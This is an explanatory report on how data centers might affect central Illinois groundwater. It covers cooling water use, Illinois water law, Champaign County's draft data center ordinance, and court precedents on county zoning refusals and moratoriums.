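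The nuclear plant at Clinton, in DeWitt County, takes in water from Clinton Lake and returns it warmer, which makes the lake evaporate faster. Roadcap and colleagues estimated the extra evaporation at 6 million to 8 million gallons a day. The plant can produce about 1,100 megawatts, so 500 megawatts of its output would account for roughly 3 million gallons a day, more than 300 times the local water use that Hut 8 expects.

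Hut 8 would not necessarily add 3 million gallons a day to the evaporation at Clinton, because the plant already runs close to full output most of the time and Hut 8 would buy its power from a regional grid. That grid includes gas plants, which use varying amounts of water, and wind farms, which use almost none. Clinton's water comes from a reservoir on Salt Creek, not from wells in the Mahomet Aquifer.

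Indirect water use weakens the case for closed-loop cooling, but probably not by enough to reverse it. If a closed loop needed an additional 150 megawatts, a very pessimistic assumption for a 500-megawatt data center, power plants would evaporate about 1 million more gallons a day at Clinton's rate. Avoiding cooling towers would save 4.8 million gallons a day. Manner's argument for towers, that they use less electricity, is stronger.

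### What nobody has measured

Much of the local evidence comes from computer models of the whole aquifer, and these are not very reliable for a single site. A link between two layers of sand can greatly affect nearby wells even if it covers less than a quarter of a square mile. The Water Survey plans to add the new aerial maps to its model, but they cover Champaign County, and Gilkie and colleagues were still looking for money to map the rest of the aquifer.

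The state's information about pumping is also limited. Abrams said one of its sources provides only annual demand, according to Capitol News Illinois. Annual totals can obscure the days when pumping most affects a neighbor's well. An evaporative data center would need the most water in hot weather, when farmers irrigate and households water their lawns.

There is little useful data on water use at local data centers. An engineer at the university's supercomputing center told IPM Newsroom that the center did not track its water use because "water is cheap". A university spokesman disagreed and said the center's water is metered and billed. Neither gave the total needed to calculate the center's WUE.

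No published study seems to have tested how a large data center's wells would affect the aquifer, near Latham or elsewhere. Logan County never got the expert report on water that its board called for in February. The usual method is an aquifer test, in which a crew pumps one well hard for a day or more and measures how far the water level drops in nearby wells. Hut 8 has had little reason to pay for such a test, since it says it will not pump groundwater for cooling.

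## What can a county demand of a data center that wants groundwater?

In most of Illinois, landowners don't need approval for the amount of groundwater they pump. A county that wants to limit a data center's wells must therefore do so mainly through zoning, by attaching conditions to the permission to build. Champaign County has drafted conditions that would ban evaporative cooling and limit water use per unit of computing, but it had apparently not adopted them by early December 2026.

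### The reasonable-use rule

Older Illinois court decisions generally let landowners pump as much as they liked, even if a neighbor's well ran dry. The Water Use Act of 1983 replaced this with a reasonable-use rule. A landowner may take water "to meet natural wants and a fair share for artificial wants", but not wastefully or maliciously, according to the Great Lakes Commission (2025), an interstate agency.

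The distinction between natural and artificial wants comes from an 1842 Illinois Supreme Court case about two steam mills on the same small stream. In a drought, a worker at the upper mill dammed the stream and took all the water, and the owner of the lower mill won damages. The court put natural wants first: drinking, household use and livestock. It treated mills and irrigation as artificial wants, which have to share what is left. Cooling a data center would almost certainly be an artificial want.

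The rule doesn't set a limit in gallons. A fair share depends on the circumstances, and a court would normally decide it only after someone's well had failed. A family whose well went dry beside a data center would have a good claim in principle, because household water comes first. But they would have to pay for a lawsuit and prove that the data center's pumping caused the problem, which is hard without measurements from before the center opened.

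### What the state requires of a large well

The Water Use Act has extra requirements for high-capacity wells. An older version of the law, reproduced by Justia, applied to new wells that could be expected to pump more than 100,000 gallons on any day. Champaign County's draft sets the threshold at 70 gallons a minute, or 100,800 gallons a day. Hut 8 expects to use less than a tenth of that amount from local sources in Logan County. A data center of the same size with evaporative cooling would need nearly 60 times the threshold.

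Anyone planning a high-capacity well must notify the local soil and water conservation district before construction. The district tells other local governments whose water systems the well might affect. It then has 30 days to review the likely effects on other users, with help from the state's water and geological surveys, and must make the findings public, according to FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 525. Conservation § 45/5. Water Conflict Resolution*. The section does not mention any power to refuse the well, so a developer could apparently drill despite an unfavorable review.

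Even the review has had problems. A 2024 report by the nonprofit Freshwater and the Chicago region's planning agency called for better coordination and funding for the reviews. By March 2026 the state was considering changes to the law, according to Freshwater's *Groundwater governance research sparks proposed changes to Illinois water use law* (2026).

Once a high-capacity well is running, its owner must report how much water it uses to the Illinois State Water Survey. Reporting has been mandatory since 2010 for public water suppliers and industries with their own supply, and since 2015 for irrigators, according to *Water Use In Illinois and the Illinois Water Inventory Program* (Wilson, 2024). The reports help scientists understand changes in the aquifer, but they do not limit pumping.

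The soil and water districts can also recommend limits on pumping in an emergency, a power that the Illinois General Assembly's *525 ILCS 45/3* lists among the Act's purposes. According to a presentation by McHenry County, this power applies only in Kankakee, Iroquois, Tazewell and McLean counties, not in Logan or Champaign.

A water authority, a local government body that voters create by referendum, has more power. It can limit water use and set priorities during a shortage. State law also lets it require permits for new wells, so it is probably the closest thing rural Illinois has to an agency that could turn down a withdrawal. The exemptions for farm and household uses would not cover a data center.

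### Why counties use zoning instead

A county without home rule would need a state law that let it create its own permit system for pumping, but it can do something similar indirectly through zoning. If a data center needs a special use permit, the county can require the owner to use a certain cooling system or report how much water it pumps as a condition of approval.

This would protect the aquifer only from data centers that need the county's permission. County zoning in Illinois largely exempts farming, so a neighboring farm could pump far more for irrigation without a permit.

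The county's conditions also don't apply inside municipalities. In December 2025, Champaign County Board chair Jennifer Locke and other board members met with Clean Cloud Energy, which scouts data center sites. Locke said she took the meeting as a "warning", IPM Newsroom reported. The company was also in talks with the village of Mahomet, where the county's moratorium doesn't apply. The village ended the talks in October after residents objected, according to *Mahomet ends talks with data center developer after community backlash* (Bottar, 2026).

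### Champaign County's draft ordinance

The Champaign County Board voted unanimously on February 19 to create a task force on data centers, according to IPM Newsroom's *A new task force in Champaign County will set parameters* (2026). The board reserved the nine seats for the building trades, the Farm Bureau, the county's economic development corporation, Prairie Rivers Network, two residents and three board members. The task force was supposed to make recommendations within three months of its first meeting, but it was still working in October.

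County zoning administrator John Hall said the draft rules came largely from Aurora's new ordinance, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *While officials debate data center regulations, residents want to know* (2026). Some of the text plainly comes from rules for solar farms. The July 29 version, Champaign County's *Data Center Task Force DRAFT Text Amendment* (2026), would require a complaint hotline before construction starts on the "PV SOLAR FARM" and a new permit if the owner added "solar conversion devices".

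The August 17 revision kept both mistakes. The second could cause trouble later because the draft doesn't clearly require a new permit when an owner installs more powerful servers in an existing building.

Under the draft, a large data center would need a special use permit from the county board instead of the ZBA. The August version defines "large" as at least 10,000 square feet of processing area or at least 24 megawatts of power, up from 10 megawatts in the staff's earlier draft. Champaign County's (2026) one-page summary for residents gives only the 24-megawatt threshold, so a developer with a big building and modest power use could wrongly conclude that the rules don't apply.

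The summary and the ordinance also differ on where large data centers could go. The ordinance lists the AG-2 farm district, the general business district and the light industrial district. The summary leaves out the business district and adds AG-1, the county's main farming district. The county will have to resolve the difference before a vote, because including AG-1 would open much more farmland to data centers.

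### The water rules

The draft would let a data center use groundwater or public water for cooling only in a closed-loop system. The July version also banned "evaporative chillers" but did not mention cooling towers, so a developer could have argued that sealed pipes connected to an outdoor tower were allowed. The August version fixes this by banning three more kinds of equipment, including open cooling towers and adiabatic coolers, which use water to cool the incoming air.

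The longer list applies regardless of where the water comes from, so it would also rule out cooling towers supplied with treated wastewater, the option that Rick Manner of the local sanitary district considers best. The task force may have decided that a simple ban was easier to enforce, but the aquifer would lose little if a data center evaporated wastewater.

The draft also caps water usage effectiveness (WUE) at 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. The cap counts only "potable" water, which usually means water fit to drink, but the water section doesn't define the word. A data center that pumped untreated groundwater into its cooling system could argue that none of this water counted and that its WUE was close to zero.

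The county could reasonably answer that untreated well water counts as potable, since many rural families drink from private wells. But water from some wells in the aquifer contains too much arsenic to meet drinking-water limits, and Illinois courts tend to resolve doubts about zoning restrictions in the landowner's favor, so the county would be safer if it changed the wording.

The county already has better wording elsewhere in the same section of the draft, where it asks for a data center's "Total Direct Water Usage", including groundwater and public water for cooling, humidification, firefighting and employees. The county could use this total to calculate WUE. The August revision did not change the definition.

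The ban on evaporative equipment makes this gap less serious, because a sealed system should need little new water however WUE is defined. The definition would matter much more if the county waived the ban for a project. The draft lets developers ask the county to waive any requirement, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County seeking legal counsel to regulate data centers* (2026).

WUE is also a ratio, so a larger data center could use more water and still meet the limit of 0.2. At that limit, a 24-megawatt data center running at full load would use about 30,000 gallons a day, and one of about 80 megawatts would reach the state's threshold for a high-capacity well. The draft doesn't cap total gallons, and it lets several large data centers share one permit.

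A developer would have to give the county a good deal of information before it could get a permit:

- estimates of average, peak and yearly water use, and how it would vary by season
- the source of the water and a plan for any withdrawals of groundwater
- an engineer's explanation of how the cooling system would use as little water as possible
- any chemicals in the cooling water, and how the owner would dispose of it

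The draft would require the wells that supply the data center to be inside the area the permit covers, so a developer could not leave a well on a neighboring farm out of the application. For wells that can pump 70 gallons a minute or more, the draft also requires compliance with the Water Use Act. The owner would have to comply with the Act anyway, but the condition might let the county enforce it through zoning.

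### Less protection for wells than from noise

The moratorium was supposed to give the county time to study groundwater, but the draft's rules are much stronger for noise than for groundwater, as this comparison of the July version shows.

| | Noise | Effects on nearby wells |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Computer model of sound within 1,500 feet | A hydrogeologist's estimate, if the ZBA requires one |
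| Baseline | 24-hour measurements of background sound | Existing well records, if the ZBA requests them |
| After opening | Study by a consultant the county chooses | Owner's annual report on water use |
| Cost to the developer | $60,000 in advance for each phase, plus any extra cost | No fee for a groundwater study |
| If the study finds a problem | Owner must apply to change the permit | No specific remedy |

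The draft doesn't require an aquifer test, and it wouldn't make the owner install monitoring wells, lower a neighbor's pump or cut back in a drought. The county board could add such conditions to a particular permit, but they would be easier to defend if they were already in the ordinance.

The difference may be partly accidental. The county copied the ordinance of Aurora, a large suburb where data center noise was already a problem and rural wells are not much of an issue. The task force may also have thought that a ban on evaporative cooling would leave little pumping to monitor. That is a fair point for an ordinary closed-loop data center, but a hydrogeologist's estimate would cost very little compared with building the data center.

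### Distance, noise and generators

A large data center would have to be at least 1,000 feet from the nearest main building on a neighbor's land, or 1,500 feet if it had chillers on its roof. Earlier wording had required only about 250 feet. The owner of the neighboring building could sign a waiver allowing a shorter distance.

Because the county would measure the required distance to a building, a data center could still go up right beside a neighbor's large empty field. Logan County's rejected ordinance measured its 500 feet to the neighbor's property, which would have protected the field as well as the house.

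The task force had not agreed on a noise limit by the end of August. In July, the staff began replacing a reference to the state's noise rules with a county limit, but members still wanted expert advice. The draft would require the noise study done after a data center opens to break the sound into narrow frequency bands, which could reveal the kind of low hum that worried Hut 8's neighbors.

The limit on ground vibration is D = K/f, where D is the farthest the ground may move, in inches, f is the number of vibrations per second, and K depends on the type of vibration and the land next door. For a steady vibration on an ordinary neighboring lot, K is 0.008, so at 20 vibrations per second the ground could move no more than 0.0004 inches. The limit is stricter near homes and, in the August version, near hospitals and schools.

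Backup generators would have to meet strict federal emission standards and could run only during power failures and tests. The owner could test no more than two at a time, on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Diesel tanks would need a second layer of containment, one of the few rules outside the water section that would also help protect groundwater.

### Electricity and closing down

Under the August version, developers could build or buy enough renewable power to cover half of the data center's peak demand, with at least half of that power on the site. Alternatively, they could install batteries able to supply half the peak demand for 15 minutes. Many developers would probably choose the batteries, which would help the grid in an emergency but wouldn't add to the electricity supply.

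The draft bans nuclear reactors on the site. In June, the task force discussed whether small reactors might one day be a good source of power, then kept the ban because a developer could ask for a waiver.

The draft has no section on decommissioning, which means taking down a data center and restoring the land after it closes. It covers only road repairs at that stage. The July text mentioned a "decommissioning plan", but that reference was gone by August. Under this draft, the county would have no guaranteed money for the work if the owner went bankrupt, although Hut 8 offered to set some aside in Logan County. The required $5 million in liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, not demolition.

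### What people wanted changed

Many of the residents who spoke on August 31 thought the draft was too weak. Gabriella DalSanto, a University of Illinois student, said it had "gaping holes" that companies would exploit, IPM Newsroom reported. Others want the county to ban data centers instead of writing permanent rules for them. Resist AI Data Centers in Champaign County started in July and held its second public teach-in on August 10, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County group rallying against data centers hosts second information session* (2026).

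Some people mainly wanted to know where the data centers would go. At one meeting, a speaker named Bryson guessed that Meta was behind one of the inquiries because it had agreed to buy the Clinton nuclear plant's entire output for 20 years starting in June 2027. The agreement is weak evidence of this, because large companies often buy power to offset what they use elsewhere, and it doesn't require Meta to build anything nearby.

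Prairie Rivers Network has helped write the draft and has also criticized it. Andrew Rehn, its representative on the task force, asked the public for comments on specific sections. His colleague Amanda Pankau said a rule limiting a data center's harm to wildlife to "a sustainable level of mortality" was too vague, and suggested that developers submit a plan for protecting habitat.

No comments on the draft from construction unions or data center companies seem to have been reported. The unions had a say in writing it through Kevin Sage of the building trades council, who is on the task force. Developers had less reason to comment, since none had applied and a company that criticized the water rules might have drawn criticism itself.

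### If the moratorium runs out first

The task force planned to finish on September 21. After the usual committee reviews and ZBA hearing, the draft could have reached the full board as early as November, according to Prairie Rivers Network's *Next Champaign County data center task force meeting needs your input* (2026).

That schedule slipped, and the task force was still working on the ordinance in mid-October, after the planned date of the first committee meeting. As of December 4, the newest post about the ordinance on Prairie Rivers Network's website was from August 17, and there was no report of a later draft or a final vote.

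If the board doesn't adopt the ordinance or extend the moratorium by mid-April 2027, the current rules will apply again. The ZBA could then approve a large data center without a county board vote. The ZBA could still attach conditions, including closed-loop cooling, but it would have to work them out for each project and defend them without a written standard.

Under Hall's usual practice, a developer who filed a complete application during the gap could also stay under the old rules, so even a gap of a few weeks could matter if a company had its application ready.

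The board could avoid a gap by extending the moratorium, as it did with the one on carbon storage. But an extension would be another zoning amendment and would need its own hearing. The original moratorium took twelve weeks from the staff's draft to the final vote, so on the same schedule the county would have to start an extension by about late January.

McLean County, northwest of Champaign County, moved faster. Its board approved permanent zoning rules for data centers in June without first pausing applications. County officials said the rules were stricter than those in most neighboring counties (Stahly, 2026, *McLean County Board approves restrictive data center zoning requirements*). The county's two largest cities, Bloomington and Normal, chose six-month moratoriums instead.

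### The resolution against tax breaks

On October 13, the Champaign County Board unanimously passed a resolution making it county policy "to not negotiate any property tax abatement agreement" with developers of hyperscale (very large) data centers, or any other concession to help them build. Because the resolution did not change the zoning ordinance, the board could pass it without the hearings that the moratorium had needed.

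The resolution covers only the county's part of the property tax bill. IPM Newsroom reported that cities, townships and other local governments can still offer tax breaks. School districts usually collect the largest share of property taxes in Illinois, so a developer could still get a substantial discount. John Farney, who in April had wanted a shorter moratorium partly for the tax revenue, urged other local governments to copy the resolution.

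According to the resolution, no company had contacted the board about building a hyperscale data center in the county. This seems to conflict with Locke's account of the December meeting with Clean Cloud Energy, unless the board didn't count a site scout's visit as a proposal.

The resolution may discourage some companies, but it also keeps the county from trading tax breaks for better protection of the aquifer. For example, the county could have offered a tax break to a developer who paid for a pipeline to bring in treated wastewater. For that deal to happen now, the county would have to change its policy, and the draft ordinance would have to allow cooling towers.

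## Can a county refuse data centers outright, and what would a court do?

Champaign County's task force wrote rules for data centers partly because its members believed the county couldn't ban them. "We do not have the legal authority to ban data centers," said Emily Rodriguez, the county board's vice chair and a task force member, at the August 31 meeting. Members also thought developers might sue over a ban, IPM Newsroom reported on September 1.

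A ban on data centers would be void from the start if the county had no power to pass it. Otherwise, a developer could still sue but might lose. Rodriguez may have put it too strongly, because a county can probably refuse most individual data centers. But a ban covering every zoning district would be much harder to defend, and the warning about lawsuits seems sound.

The residents who spoke that night mostly replied that the county should be tougher. George Hardebeck said companies would take advantage of weak rules because for them "it's about winning". Gabriella DalSanto, the student who had criticized the draft's "gaping holes", urged the task force to listen before it had someone's injury or death on its conscience. Neither speaker answered the legal point, but a county can write very strict rules without banning data centers.

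### What a developer would have to prove

The leading Illinois case concerned a triangular piece of vacant land near Des Plaines, a Chicago suburb. It lay between two busy four-lane roads and a deep ditch. Cook County had zoned it for single-family houses, but the owner wanted to build a gas station.

In *La Salle National Bank v. County of Cook* (1957), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the landowner. The owner's witnesses had valued the land at $8,000 to $10,000 for houses and $30,000 to $40,000 for business. The county's only witness, a city planner, testified that four or five houses would fit and that a business would bring more traffic and glare, but he did not discuss the land's value.

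The county lost even though the legal test favored it. Courts presume that zoning is valid, and a landowner needs clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption. Judges should interfere only if a restriction is arbitrary or has no real connection to public health, safety or welfare. The court listed six things they may consider:

1. how the neighbors use their land and how the county has zoned it
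2. how much the restriction lowers the property's value
3. how far that loss promotes public health, safety or welfare
4. what the public gains, compared with the hardship to the owner
5. whether the land suits the uses its zoning allows
6. how long the land has been vacant under that zoning, given the development around it

Later courts added three more factors: whether the community has a comprehensive plan, whether the restriction fits that plan, and whether the community needs the proposed use. No single factor decides a case.

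If there is room for a difference of opinion about whether a restriction is reasonable, the local government's judgment stands, even if a judge thinks another choice would have been better, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *Krom v. City of Elmhurst* (1956). But the La Salle judges added that conflicting expert testimony doesn't automatically make a restriction debatable. So a county can't protect itself just by hiring someone to disagree with the developer's expert.

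A data center can raise the price of land by more than that gas station would have. In Kendall County, southwest of Chicago, a private equity company bought about 230 acres from a farm operator in 2023 for around $8.5 million. A year later, the data center company CyrusOne paid nearly $61 million for the land, according to Illinois Times. The price had risen about sevenfold, so a landowner whose sale fell through because a county refused the project could show a very large loss.

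That loss wouldn't be enough to win. The La Salle court said a loss in value matters when the public welfare does not require the restriction. The land near Des Plaines was also empty and poorly suited to houses, while a typical data center site in central Illinois is a working farm on good soil. Its owner would find it hard to argue that farm zoning makes no sense there.

### Banning data centers in every district

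Under the state's Counties Code, a county can prohibit uses that don't fit a district's character. This gives a county good grounds to keep data centers out of farm or residential districts. Those grounds are weaker in an industrial district, where the county may already allow factories and warehouses that are just as large and noisy.

A complete ban would treat data centers as incompatible with every zoning district. A developer could argue that this exceeds the power the legislature granted, and a county without home rule would have little other authority to rely on. This is probably the best argument for what Rodriguez told residents.

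Some states are stricter about complete bans. Michigan's zoning law, for example, generally prevents a local government from excluding a land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it. The Illinois Counties Code doesn't seem to have a similar general rule, so an Illinois judge would probably apply the La Salle factors to the plaintiff's land.

The county could still lose, because the developer would choose the site. It could pick industrial land beside a substation, far from any house, and propose closed-loop cooling with city water. The county would then have to explain why the public welfare required keeping a data center out of even that site. If the county had instead refused a project on farmland, it could have defended its decision with evidence about nearby wells, soil and homes.

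The county could answer that data centers can still build in cities and villages despite its ban. A judge might find this persuasive if a nearby city had suitable land and was willing to accept them.

Strict rules are legally safer than a ban if each rule has its own justification. For instance, a minimum distance from homes reduces the noise residents hear, and a limit on evaporative cooling saves water. But if no realistic project could meet all the rules, a developer could argue that they amount to a ban.

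### How courts review a county board's vote

Section 5-12012.1 of the Counties Code governs lawsuits over a county board's decisions on zoning applications, including special uses and rezonings. Anyone challenging a decision must sue within 90 days. The court reviews the decision "de novo" and "as a legislative decision", according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Actions subject to de novo review; due process*.

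In this de novo review, the judge can hear new evidence but must decide only whether the board acted arbitrarily or denied someone a fair procedure. The term, Latin for "anew", is misleading here because it usually means that a judge decides a question without deferring to whoever decided it first.

The timing suggests that the legislature wrote this section because it was dissatisfied with a different approach. In 2002, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a local government acts somewhat like a court when it holds a hearing on a special use. An appellate court soon applied the same idea to counties. Judges could then review a county's decision for legal errors and for findings that went against the weight of the evidence.

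In 2006, the Illinois General Assembly told courts to treat county zoning decisions as legislative. The law covered zoning changes that a county board had "adopted", and an appellate court held that this wording left out refusals of special uses. The General Assembly's *Public Act 095-0843*, which took effect in 2009, changed the wording to "any decision". Courts now give a county board's refusal the same kind of review as an approval.

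Logan County has already won a case under this section. In 2012, its board rezoned 280 acres for a limestone quarry, although the Zoning Board of Appeals (ZBA) had split 2–2 and made no recommendation. Neighbors complained that witnesses at the ZBA hearing had not testified under oath, which they said state law required.

The Illinois Appellate Court declined to consider that complaint in *Schreiner v. The County of Logan* (2021). It said the neighbors could win only by showing that the rezoning was arbitrary or that the county had denied them notice or a chance to be heard. The neighbors had attended all the hearings. The order is not binding precedent, but it relied on a published Illinois Appellate Court decision about the matching law for cities, *Conaghan v. The City of Harvard* (2016).

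Schreiner probably does not help Logan County's May moratorium, although the moratorium also broke the procedural rules. The quarry's neighbors in Schreiner got their hearings, but the county never held one on the moratorium. The section also covers decisions on a "petition or application", and the board had acted on its own motion.

Section 5-12012.1 covers county boards, but in Champaign County the ZBA still decides on data center permits. A developer that the ZBA turned down could probably ask a judge to examine the evidence more closely than if the county board had refused the permit. The draft ordinance would move the decision to the county board, which should make a refusal easier to defend.

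### Takings and temporary pauses

A developer that wins under La Salle normally gets a chance to build, but it can win money if it proves a "taking". The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the US Supreme Court has long held that a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far.

The threat of damages can put pressure on a small county. The developer that sued Hill County, Texas, asked for $100 million, and the commissioners voted unanimously to end their moratorium two weeks after starting it, according to The Texas Tribune. They replaced it with a checklist for developers, which Shane Brassell, who heads the county government, thought had a stronger legal basis. The $100 million was only a demand, so we can infer little from it about what an Illinois county would owe.

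Two US Supreme Court decisions set the main rules. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the court held that a government must usually pay if a regulation permanently removes all economically beneficial use of someone's land. For smaller losses, judges follow *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the kind of action the government took.

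The best-known moratorium case came from Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border. Building on the slopes around the lake was sending soil and nutrients into the water and clouding it. In the early 1980s, a regional agency stopped most building on sensitive land for a total of 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property during that time and that the agency owed them compensation under the Lucas rule.

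The US Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The majority reasoned that land under a temporary ban keeps some value because the owner can use it again once the ban ends. It also worried that governments would rush their planning if they had to pay for every delay. A court must therefore use the Penn Central approach for a moratorium, which makes it much harder for the owner to win.

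A pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban because the county can argue that the landowner has lost only time, and that the county needed that time to write rules. The argument is stronger if the county is actually writing them. Champaign County could point to its task force and drafts, while Logan County had let its first pause end without doing the study it had promised.

The Tahoe majority suggested that courts might view a moratorium of more than a year with special skepticism, but it did not set a limit. Champaign County's moratorium lasts 365 days. If the board extends it, the county should be ready to explain what remains to be done and why a year wasn't enough.

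Even a permanent ban would rarely be a taking of central Illinois farmland, because the owner could keep farming. An owner of industrial land suited to almost nothing but a data center might have a better claim, but such land must be rare. A developer suing over a ban would probably do better under La Salle.

Tahoe-Sierra also doesn't address whether a county followed state procedure, so it couldn't have saved Logan County's moratorium, which lacked the required hearing.

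### When a developer can keep the old rules

Landowners generally have no right to keep the zoning they started with. Illinois makes an exception for owners with a "vested right". To acquire this right, an owner must have spent substantial money or taken on substantial obligations in good faith, relying on a permit or the probability of getting one. The Illinois Supreme Court discussed this test in *1350 Lake Shore Associates v. Healey* (2006), a dispute over a planned high-rise in Chicago.

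A company would have a strong claim if it bought land already zoned for data centers, got a building permit and poured the foundations before the county changed its rules. Its claim would be very weak if it had only an option to buy farmland and still needed a rezoning. Money it spent after learning of a coming rule change would count for less, because that spending might not be in good faith.

The size of the project matters too. A judge might not consider a few hundred thousand dollars for engineering drawings substantial for a $5 billion data center.

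The court's test is stricter than John Hall's usual practice in Champaign County, which is to apply the rules in force when a developer files. Under it, filing an application does not by itself create a vested right. But a developer who spent money because of Hall's assurances might have a better argument that its reliance was reasonable.

Champaign County has no known applications, so its board is in a good position to adopt strict rules now. It would face more risk if it waited until a company had bought land and begun work under the current ordinance.

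### A refusal to protect the Mahomet Aquifer

Suppose the Champaign County Board refused a special use permit for a 500-megawatt data center on farmland, citing protection of the Mahomet Aquifer, and the developer sued. The outcome would depend heavily on the site and the cooling system.

| What a judge may consider | Evidence that would help the county | Evidence that would help the developer |
|---|---|---|
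| Nearby land | Homes that depend on shallow wells | A substation, factories or other large wells |
| Loss of value | The land is still profitable to farm | A buyer offered several times the farm price |
| Public welfare | A test at the site shows that neighbors' wells would fail | The cooling system would need very little water |
| Public gain and private hardship | No permit condition would protect the wells | A limit on pumping would solve the problem |
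| Suitability | Good soil and reliable harvests | Land that is difficult to farm |
| Time vacant | Crops every year | Years without any use |
| County plan | The refusal follows the plan's groundwater policies | The county approved similar wells under the same plan |
| Need for the project | Other suitable sites nearby | A shortage of sites, jobs or tax revenue |

If the data center used evaporative cooling and its own wells, the county would have a good chance of having its refusal upheld in court. The data center might use nearly 5 million gallons a day, and pumping on that scale has already harmed private wells elsewhere over the aquifer. The board could also use its Land Resource Management Plan to show that it cared about existing wells long before the developer arrived.

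The evidence would still need to be local, because general figures for the aquifer can't show what would happen to a particular family's well. The county would want an aquifer test near the site and a hydrogeologist who could explain the results in court. It would also want an appraiser, since Cook County offered no evidence on property value in La Salle, and that probably hurt its case.

If a data center used closed-loop cooling and water were the county's only reason for refusing it, the county would probably lose. The developer could point out that many farms pump far more for irrigation and that the state forecasts plenty of water in the aquifer as a whole. A judge might well ask why the county hadn't approved the project with a limit on its water use.

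The comparison with farms is a little unfair, because the county can't use zoning to refuse an irrigation system. But the developer could also compare the data center to a food processor or an ethanol plant. In La Salle, the lower court found Cook County's zoning discriminatory partly because the county allowed businesses at similar intersections.

The developer might also quote Rodriguez, who said in April that any data center relying on the aquifer would be "DOA", to argue that she had already made up her mind. The quote probably wouldn't defeat the county's case, since courts treat these votes as legislative and legislators are allowed to have opinions. Evidence that the board had ignored its own water study would hurt the county much more.

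The county would be safer in court if it based a refusal on several well-supported reasons. Noise, the loss of good farmland and closeness to homes might together justify a refusal that a small effect on groundwater could not justify alone.

### How Sangamon County approved CyrusOne

No Illinois court seems to have ruled on a county's refusal of a large data center. The closest recent case came from Sangamon County, where the board approved one.

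CyrusOne wanted to build a $500 million, 636-megawatt data center on about 280 acres of farmland near Waverly. The company's largest operating data center had a capacity of less than 170 megawatts. CyrusOne projected $98 million in property taxes over 20 years and offered roughly $20 million more for fire districts, water projects and school programs, according to Springfield Business Journal.

About 700 people came to the county board's March 23 meeting, which the county had moved to a convention center. Most speakers opposed the project. The board first voted down a motion to postpone the decision. After nearly three hours of comments, Craig Hall, who represented the area, asked his colleagues to vote again. He said the local township's trustees had told him, "We're not for sale." Two members changed their votes, and the motion passed 15–13.

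The water issue differed from the one in Champaign County. The project would get water from a cooperative that buys it from Waverly Lake, which serves about 900 people. Bradd Hout, a CyrusOne official, said the lake was losing capacity and that the company would help pay to restore it. He also said no occupied homes in Sangamon County were within half a mile of the site, Capitol City Now reported. His statement would be useful evidence on the first La Salle factor, though it doesn't cover any homes across the county line.

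The delay lasted two weeks. On April 7, another attempt to postpone the vote failed, and the board approved the project 17–10 with one abstention, according to Capitol City Now's *Data center is a go* (2026). Some news reports call the approval a rezoning, but later accounts of the court case describe a conditional use permit.

CyrusOne had told residents to expect 100 permanent jobs. On May 20, it signed an agreement with the state for a 20-year tax break. The agreement requires at least 25 jobs, starting in late 2027, and $500 million of investment by March 2031. By early July, the company hadn't bought the land. If the county had somehow withdrawn its approval then, CyrusOne's claim to a vested right would have depended on what else it had spent.

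### The neighbors' lawsuit

People living near the site sued the county and its board on July 6, the last day the 90-day limit allowed. They wanted a judge to declare the approval invalid. Their lawyer, Chloe Russell, made a mixture of arguments, Illinois Times reported:

- The approved resolution had the wrong date, March 23 instead of April 7.
- CyrusOne's application was incomplete.
- The project did not meet mandatory standards in the county's zoning ordinance.
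- The board had no rational basis for its findings, and it was arbitrary to put an industrial use in a farm district.
- The two-page ordinance that first allowed data centers, passed in July 2025, conflicted with the county's comprehensive plan.

The neighbors also said the county did not know how the data center would affect nearby farms, homes and a dog kennel that had been there for nearly 20 years. One alleged gap in the application was whether utilities had committed to supplying the project, according to WLDS's *Dismissal Ruling on Sangamon Data Center Case pending* (2026).

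The county's administrator, Brian McFadden, said the county had followed the proper procedures. In court, its lawyers argued that the board had acted reasonably because the project could bring growth, jobs and tax revenue. They said the board could value economic development more than "the potential for a little bit of pollution" (Raju, 2026, *Judge weighs data center lawsuit's future*).

That was blunt, but it is close to the legal test. The neighbors had to show that no reasonable board could have made this choice, which is much harder than showing that the board chose badly.

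Some of their arguments also had the same weakness as the quarry neighbors' case in Logan County. A wrong date or an incomplete application might break the county's own rules, but under Schreiner the neighbors would also have to show that the mistake had made the process unfair to them, and residents had spoken for hours before the March vote. Their argument about the comprehensive plan was more promising because courts consider whether zoning fits a county's plan.

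The county moved to dismiss the case, and Judge Adam Giganti dismissed it on November 6, before trial. He wrote that the board was responsible for managing county money and had authority over zoning, public health and building safety, Raju reported. He also found that county officials had conducted an open process, according to WLDS's *Sangamon County data center lawsuit dismissed* (2026).

Neither reason directly addresses the complaint that CyrusOne's application had gaps. If Giganti took the same narrow view of his role as the judges in Schreiner did, he may not have needed to address it.

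He dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means the neighbors can't file the same claims again. They could still appeal, normally within 30 days, but the thirtieth day was a Sunday, so they had until December 7. No appeal had been reported by December 5.

### Would a refusal get the same deference?

Giganti's decision suggests that neighbors will find it very hard to overturn a county's approval if the board held proper hearings and had some plausible reason for its vote. The decision isn't binding on other judges, and the neighbors in this case never got to present their evidence at a trial. But it fits what the appellate court said about Logan County's quarry.

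The homeowners' association that sued Cook County in the 1970s persuaded an appellate court to strike down the zoning change. The county board had missed its own deadline for acting on the ZBA's recommendation, and the county admitted that it had no comprehensive plan, which weakened the presumption in its favor, according to LexPlug. The legislature narrowed these cases in 2006, and a board with a plan and properly conducted hearings is much safer today.

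In principle, courts should give a refusal much the same deference as an approval. The legislature deliberately made the review section cover "any decision", and a board that may approve a project for its jobs may presumably also reject one to avoid noise. If Sangamon County's board had turned CyrusOne down over noise and the loss of farmland, its lawyers could have made almost the same argument about its right to choose.

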